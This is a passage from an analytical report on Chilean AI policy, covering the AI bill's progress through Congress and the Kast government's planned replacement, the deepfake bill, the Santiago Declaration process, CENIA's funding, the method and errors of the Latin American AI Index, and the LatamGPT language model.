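They add that nobody can sort general models by use in advance, because the same model can write advertisements and assess loan applications. The EU ran into this problem with its AI Act, which was first drafted in 2021, before generative AI was widespread. Legislators later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. Chile would also be copying the Act without the data protection and cybersecurity regimes that Europe could already rely on.

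In place of the bill, the authors propose:

- **Sector laws.** Congress would amend existing laws where it found gaps, and the supervisors of each sector would enforce them.
- **Technical standards.** General standards for how developers build models would replace the legal risk categories.
- **Prior audits in the public sector.** State bodies would have to register their systems and show that someone had tested or audited them before spending money on them. People affected by a recommendation or prediction could ask for the reasons in terms they understand.
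- **Ordinary civil liability.** Victims would normally have to prove fault, with presumptions in their favour only where a sector law provided them.

Parts of this are persuasive. Some Chilean regulators have already begun to address AI in their own sectors. The consumer agency, Sernac, has issued guidance on AI, and the financial regulator has consulted on rules for algorithmic trading and investment advice. The proposal for public bodies is also stricter than the bill, which requires no audit before use.

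The argument against classifying AI by use is less convincing. The bill would treat the shop's chatbot and the surgeon's differently, much as the paper proposes. The difficulty is that a model's developer may not know what it will be used for, although the company that deploys it normally does. Chile does have a general law on electricity, but it governs the power industry, not every use of electricity.

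Sector laws also depend on someone noticing the gap and filling it. The job applicant whom an interview tool marks down for her accent would have to wait for Congress to amend labour law, and applicants for housing or university places would need other amendments. General technical standards would apply across all sectors but would need an enforcer, so much of the paper's objection to the bill would apply to them too.

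The Chamber's changes resolved few of these objections. Removing the council ended the complaints about its membership, and the shorter text gives companies fewer provisions to interpret. The government also said its amendments made the rules more precise and did more for innovation. But the risk categories stayed, the enforcer got no money, and Amunátegui and colleagues were still criticising vague principles and an overambitious purpose after the bill had reached the Senate.

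### The Senate's Future Challenges Committee

The bill went to the Future Challenges Committee, which has a long record on new technology and has helped to run Congreso Futuro, an annual gathering of scientists and the public that began in 2011. A youth edition in August 2026, which covered AI and the future of work, drew more than 3,000 people in person and online, according to Senado de Chile's *Congreso Jóvenes Futuro 2026* (2026).

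Senators from the committee, led by Guido Girardi, were also behind the 2021 neurorights amendment to the constitution. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It also requires legislators to give special protection to brain activity and the information derived from it.

Girardi brought the best-known case under the amendment after leaving the Senate. Emotiv, an American company, had sold him a headset that records the brain's electrical signals and stored his data on its servers. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the health and customs authorities to check that the device complied with Chilean rules. The short constitutional clause gave Girardi a remedy without any AI law, but he had to go to court, and the deletion order covered only his data.

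Also in 2023, the committee brought together more than 120 specialists to discuss AI. Amunátegui and colleagues report that the group agreed on the need to regulate basic principles but wanted to avoid overregulation. The committee concluded that Chile was not yet ready to adopt a framework law and should first examine where AI strained existing laws. Less than three years later, a bill for such a framework was before the committee.

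The committee was studying the bill by June 2026 and invited Science Minister Ximena Lincolao to its 13 July session, according to *Movimientos de proyectos relevantes* (2026), a bulletin from the national chamber of commerce (CNC). By the end of August, the government had announced that it would replace the text.

### Lincolao's replacement amendment

Lincolao called Boric's bill "incongruous" and objected that it followed European law in concentrating on prevention and prohibitions. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported on 30 August that the government would, within days, present an amendment replacing the entire bill, and that it was looking to the United States and Singapore for ways to encourage investment and innovation. Corvalán's *Ministra Lincolao y parlamentarios buscan argumentos en Washington frente al debate* (2026) reported that Lincolao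 and a group of legislators were in Washington in late September to study other countries' standards and governance. The amendment was still being prepared.

On her return, she explained her reasoning in an interview with Gómez (2026), published as *Ximena Lincolao*. She described a flexible framework law that would enable development, and called the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma. She accepted that AI would increase unemployment but trusted in training. She also wanted to change the tone of the debate because "fear paralyses". According to Cooperativa, she argues that a country that only observes is a passenger, so she wants the law to allow testing and experimentation at every level.

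However, if safety and innovation are compatible, that is also a reason to keep safety rules. The Boric ministry made much the same argument in defence of its own bill. The important question is what would replace the risk categories, and Lincolao has said far more publicly about what she wants to enable than about what she would forbid. In *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*, experts consulted by Corvalán (2026) warned that it would be difficult to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

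The foreign examples she cites do not settle this question. Singapore has no law that regulates AI directly, but it has rules on data protection and financial services, and an official framework for testing AI systems. The United States has no central AI law, though California passed an AI law for large developers in 2025. A light AI law in Chile, by contrast, would rest on a data protection law that is not yet in force.

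Japan may be a closer precedent. Its 2025 law on promoting AI sets principles and assigns responsibilities without any risk categories, and leaves the detail to later laws and policies. Amunátegui and colleagues regard it as favourable to development but incomplete on critical questions. Lincolao plans to drop the risk categories, as they recommend, but keep the general law, which they consider a mistake.

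The draft then drew technical, legal and fiscal objections from the Finance Ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that manages the government's legislation, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026), published on 4 November. The fiscal dispute was over a proposal to give technology companies 100 percent accelerated depreciation. Normally a company that spends 10 million dollars on servers with a five-year life deducts 2 million a year from its taxable profit. Under the proposal it could deduct all 10 million at once. Much of the tax saved at first would be paid later, but the treasury would lose revenue in the early years, and the deferral would continue for as long as companies kept buying equipment.

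A tax break added to the AI bill in the Senate would also be open to challenge on two grounds. Under the Chilean constitution, tax laws must begin in the Chamber of Deputies, and amendments must relate directly to a bill's central ideas.

### The committee's vote

In early November the Future Challenges Committee voted on the existing bill because, according to CNN Chile, the government had not filed the replacement amendment the committee expected. All five members approved the bill in general: the chair, Rojo Edwards, and Daniella Cicardini, Ricardo Celis, Luciano Cruz-Coke and Manuel José Ossandón. The committee set 4 December as a provisional deadline for amendments, including the ministry's. It is not yet confirmed whether the government met that deadline.

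The vote was unanimous across parties, but it approved the bill only in general and did not endorse the risk categories. It changed the government's situation in one respect, because the existing text can now move forward even if the replacement never arrives.

The full Senate votes next on the bill in general, before considering amendments and individual articles. Any changes would have to go back to the Chamber, and if deputies rejected them, a joint committee of both houses would try to settle the differences. Lincolao's text would therefore need the agreement of deputies. A new Chamber took office in March 2026, after the previous one had approved the bill by 63 votes to 47.

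In *Ley de IA en Chile*, an opinion column published on 3 November, Gandolfi (2026) warned of the risk of regulating too late. He argued that the debate should be about which form of governance would let Chile protect people while developing its own AI, rather than a quarrel between politicians or between those who want to speed the technology up and those who want to restrict it.

### Narrower bills

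Deputies have agreed much more readily on a bill that addresses a specific harm. In July 2026 the Chamber approved in general a bill on deepfakes, or realistic digital imitations of people (Boletín 17.795-19), with 128 votes in favour, twice as many as the AI bill received the year before. The deepfake bill would create a right to "digital integrity" and impose duties on platforms and people who create content, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026).

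The new right would protect a person's image, body and voice as essential parts of their identity. According to Inversor Latam's *La Cámara de Diputados de Chile aprobó un proyecto de ley* (2026), it would continue after death, so heirs could act if someone used AI to recreate a dead relative without permission. The imitations bill gives the person imitated a right of their own, while the AI bill puts duties on operators, so a voice actor whose voice was cloned would not need to know whether the software was high-risk.

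The size of the vote gives some support to the Catholic University's preference for narrower laws, at least as a way to get legislation through Congress. People can more easily imagine being harmed by a fake video than by a badly documented risk management process. But a narrow subject does not guarantee quick progress. Another motion, which would limit AI development to protect fundamental rights (Boletín 17.112-19), was on the Chamber's agenda for 6 May 2026, but deputies did not reach it, according to CNC's *Movimientos proyectos semanas del 04 al 08 de mayo* (2026). They moved it to the top of the agenda for 12 May.

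Two further bills address AI developers' needs but would not help people harmed by automated decisions. One would create a national system for managing data (Boletín 17.590-05), and the other would set rules for transferring technology and knowledge (Boletín 16.686-19).

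## Chile's role in Latin American AI governance

Chile began promoting common AI rules for Latin America before adopting its own. Since 2023 it has hosted a ministerial summit on AI ethics, and its national AI centre, CENIA, has published a regional AI index and led the training of a Latin American language model. These initiatives did not require Congress to pass the AI bill.

### The Santiago summit and its successors

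On 23 and 24 October 2023, ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean met in Santiago to discuss the ethics of AI. Chile held the meeting with UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank. Mediabanco (2023) counted 18 countries at the opening, while 20 backed the resulting *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), according to InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

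The signatories took up UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the ethics of AI as a starting point for their own policies, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023). Their concrete commitments were mostly about procedure, as a summary in CEDIA's *Declarations of Santiago* shows:

- A working group would prepare an Intergovernmental Council on AI for Latin America and the Caribbean.
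- Chile would lead the group and call a meeting in the first half of 2024.
- Each country would name a contact person.
- UNESCO and CAF would give the group technical and financial support for two years.

The Declaration is not binding, and a government that signed it and then did nothing would face no penalty. CAF hoped that the region could set AI policy as a bloc, which would give small countries more influence over foreign AI companies than they have alone. The Declaration mainly created a forum for seeking the common positions that a bloc would need.

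Other countries have since hosted the talks. Colombia held a ministerial summit in Cartagena in August 2024. The summit's declaration, published by Colombia's technology ministry (MinTIC, 2024), acknowledged the process begun in Santiago and looked ahead to a second ethics summit in Montevideo. It lists 17 participating countries, including Chile and Brazil but not Mexico. According to the OECD's database entry for the *Declaración de Santiago*, the third ethics summit took place in Santo Domingo in June 2026 and approved a roadmap for 2026–2027 on subjects including regulation, work, vulnerable groups and the environment. UNESCO and CAF were still supporting the process.

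Chile started a process that others have continued. *Unpacking the Declaración de Santiago*, an undated post by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, describes the promised council as still being set up. So far, the process has mainly produced declarations and roadmaps.

### CENIA's money and independence

CENIA is a private non-profit corporation that relies heavily on public money. Its core grant came from an ANID programme that funds whole research centres over several years. ANID's *Chilean National Center for Artificial Intelligence Research (CENIA)* (2021) gives the grant's term as 2021 to 2025. The corporation has legally existed since 8 February 2022, according to the Servicio de Registro Civil e Identificación's *Certificado de Directorio de Persona Jurídica sin Fines de Lucro* (2026). It elected its board that day to a five-year term ending in February 2027.

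CENIA is closer to the government in practice than in law. The science ministry does not run the centre, but it designs ANID's grant programmes, and CENIA's director advised on the 2024 policy update.

In its third year, CENIA signed 15 contracts with industry and earned US$644,000 from technology projects, according to its *Memoria Año 2024* (2025). The report describes this sum as 27 percent of total income in one place and of core income in another. Whichever is correct, that income would be about US$2.4 million.

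CENIA is a small operation. According to its published accounts (CENIA, 2026), it spent 2.9 billion pesos in 2024, or roughly US$3 million, and lost 1.06 billion. In 2025 it cut spending by about a third, to 1.9 billion pesos, and reduced the loss to 217 million. That budget has to support five lines of research, training courses, the index and part of the work on a language model. The original grant is at the end of its term, and a state agency under the Kast government will decide whether to renew core funding.

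### How the Latin American AI Index works

CENIA has produced the Latin American AI Index (ILIA) since 2023, with the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC), based in Santiago, as its main partner. The index measures how ready countries are to develop and use AI, how much they already do so, and how they govern it.

Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*, set out the method. The 2025 edition had more than 100 basic measures, which CENIA grouped into three dimensions:

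| Dimension | Share of total | Components and their shares of the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors | 40% | Infrastructure 45%, data 25%, talent 30% |
| Research, development and adoption | 35% | Research 40%, innovation and development 30%, adoption 30% |
| Governance | 25% | Vision and institutions 50%, international participation 20%, regulation 30% |

CENIA adjusts many of the raw figures for population or income. It then converts each figure to a scale of 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × (x − min) / (max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest values. If 5G reached 10 percent of people in the worst-covered country and 60 percent in the best, a country with 35 percent coverage would score 50. For measures where less is better, such as the price of broadband, the scale is reversed. CENIA then averages the measures within each indicator and applies the weights.

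The 2025 weights have some odd effects. National AI strategy can contribute up to 6.25 points to a country's total, more than the 4.5 available for all its computing capacity. AI-specific regulation is worth at most 0.75 points, so Chile's position would be almost the same whether Congress passed Boric's bill, Lincolao's replacement or neither.

Some countries do not publish every figure, so CENIA estimates the missing ones. It usually predicts a missing value from related measures, repeating the calculation until the result stabilizes and looks consistent with the other data. In other cases it uses the value from a similar country. The Dominican Republic, for example, received Guatemala's score for research spending because the two file similar numbers of patents per person. Such estimates are common in international indexes, but they involve judgment, so small differences between countries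 deserve little weight.

### Chile's first place

The fourth edition of the ILIA came out on 20 October 2026 and covers 20 countries. Chile came first with 71.4 points, followed by Brazil with 68.4 and Uruguay with 67, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026). Colombia was fourth with 56.8. Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial* lists Mexico, the region's second-largest economy, at 52.

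Chile ranked first in the Latin American AI Index for the fourth time in a row, Nogales (2026) reported in *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA*. But the country has only 2.1 percent of the region's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. That share is low even for Chile's size, since it has about 3 percent of the population of the countries in the index. Brazil has 92 percent of the region's processing capacity, and Germany has 29 times as much as Brazil.

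An estimated 13.5 percent of Chilean companies used AI, well below the rates the science minister cited in 2024. The new edition also compares the region with Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore. Chile is far behind these countries in infrastructure, research and adoption, according to Corvalán (2026), in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*.

According to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026), 85 percent of the countries have a national AI strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have a budget for carrying theirs out. Chile therefore has no such budget for its 177 measures.

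CENIA has a conflict of interest in ranking Chile because it is a Chilean centre that depends on state funding. La Región Hoy published an announcement of the 2023 summit that used the index as proof of Chile's leadership and presented the summit as a way to strengthen that leadership. CENIA's own work also affects the results, because the index counts papers at leading AI conferences, where its researchers publish. The EU paid for the 2025 edition, which acknowledges support from ANID, Google and Amazon Web Services.

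CENIA's staff made spreadsheet mistakes in the 2024 edition, including dividing Colombia's count of unicorns (private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars) by Chile's population. They also left conference papers out of the research score. Correcting these errors lowered Chile's total from 73.07 to 70.19 and Brazil's from 69.30 to 64.27. The mistakes had therefore understated Chile's lead, which is some evidence that CENIA was not skewing the results in its own country's favour.

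They do count against the index's precision. The published correction for unicorns still looks wrong, because it gives Cuba, which has none, the same score as Brazil, which has 17. An error of several points in a country's total is also larger than Chile's current three-point lead.

CENIA's best answer to suspicion is that it publishes the index's weights, formulas and mistakes. An advisory committee of 70 people from 18 countries helps check the data and had ten days to comment on the 2025 draft. In ECLAC's press material, the partners defend the index as a diagnostic tool and a roadmap for policy. This describes its use well but does not address the conflict of interest, which an outside team could address better by recalculating the scores. For now, the index is good evidence that Chile belongs in the leading group with Brazil and Uruguay, but it only weakly supports ranking Chile ahead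 of them.

### LatamGPT

CENIA has developed LatamGPT, a large language model, with institutions across the region. It is meant to reduce the linguistic and cultural biases of existing models, according to Linna's *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT* (2026). The leading models learn mostly from English, and their Spanish often blurs national differences. BioBioChile's *80% de modelos de IA no logra reconocer el español chileno* (2026) reported in October that four in five models failed to recognise Chilean Spanish and kept answering like Argentines.

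A regional model would not solve every problem of this kind. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared search engines with AI assistants on recent events in nine countries. The assistants generally drew on a narrower range of news sources and showed local users less news from their own country. This bias comes at least partly from how an assistant searches the web, so an assistant built on LatamGPT could have it too.

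CENIA started by looking for text, and by early 2025 it had partnerships in more than ten countries to collect and clean Latin American data. It had also trained early versions of the model on its own computers. For the version that President Boric presented in February 2026, the developers started from Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta, and continued its training on regional material. This is far cheaper than training from scratch, because Llama 3.1 already has a general command of language. They used Amazon's cloud for the main training. The project cost about US$550,000, most of which came from CAF and CENIA. CENIA has also been working with the University of Tarapacá, in the far north of Chile, on a US$10 million computing centre for larger models.

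LatamGPT's developers relied on agreements with text owners, which gave them legal access but limited how much they could collect. The 2026 index report cites LatamGPT in arguing for clearer rules on text and data mining. The copyright exception in Boric's original bill was meant to allow such mining. The recommendation is reasonable, though CENIA would be one of its main beneficiaries.

CENIA describes LatamGPT as open and intends developers, universities and public bodies to build on it. The model derives from Llama, so Meta's licence applies. The licence allows free use and adaptation but sets conditions, including separate permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so it does not meet the usual definition of open source. LatamGPT gives the region only limited technological independence, because its developers built it on an American model and trained it on an American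 cloud.

There is little evidence yet on whether the extra training worked. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) tested models on questions about Latin American culture and lists LatamGPT, but leaves its scores blank. For comparison, a small version of Llama 3.1 scored 69.2 on Spanish-language questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America and 76.0 on those about Spain. Mistral-large, a much bigger French model, scored 85.4 and 87.6. The larger model knew more about Latin America and had a smaller gap between the two regions, so general progress in AI may remove much of the problem that LatamGPT was meant to solve.

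LatamGPT also faces competition within the region. The same study includes PatagonIA, a model from a Chilean engineering institute and the company WideLabs. Uruguay's new national AI centre plans to develop specialised language models, according to *Centro Nacional de IA busca generar “conocimiento profundo”* (Barrios, 2026). The centre's director wants to connect universities, the state and industry, much as CENIA does in Chile. In *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano*, written for the digital rights organisation Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) used LatamGPT's launch to ask which steps the region should prioritise.

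LatamGPT has little funding and is built on Llama 3.1, a July 2024 model that newer open models have long since overtaken. The collected texts and the experience of training a large model are likely to outlast this version, because CENIA and its partners can use both with a better base model. In October 2026 the index still presented LatamGPT as an example of the shared public goods that the region needs.

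### Wider forums and the change of government

Chile has also made commitments outside the region, adopting the OECD's AI Principles in 2019. The principles call for AI that respects human rights, is transparent and secure, and has someone accountable for it. They are not binding and let each government choose its methods, so a law without risk categories could be compatible with them.

UNESCO's Recommendation is more awkward for the Kast government, because it says states should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Chile endorsed it in 2021 and then made it the basis of the Santiago Declaration. If Lincolao's text dropped the bill's banned uses along with its risk categories, Chile would retreat from standards it had urged on its neighbours, though it would break no binding obligation.

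Chile has been one participant among many in AI governance at the UN. The General Assembly decided in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue gives all member states a place to discuss AI policy but cannot make rules for them. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations to set it up.

The Kast government has looked more to the United States, as Lincolao's September visit to Washington and her ministry's memorandum with OpenAI show. But she has not turned away from the regional projects. At the launch of the 2026 index, she acknowledged Chile's earlier efforts and said the government was studying how to enter other parts of the AI industry, such as semiconductors, where Chile's minerals and mining experience might help. "We should have started earlier," she said. At the same event, the EU's ambassador described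 continuing cooperation with Chile on cybersecurity.

So far the new government has changed Chile's regional position less than it has changed the AI bill. Other countries host the summits, and CENIA still works with its international partners on the index and LatamGPT. Chile's claim to be a model for regulation has weakened more. In 2023 it could present itself as the country that would be first to turn UNESCO's principles into law, but its science minister now considers the resulting European-style bill a mistake.
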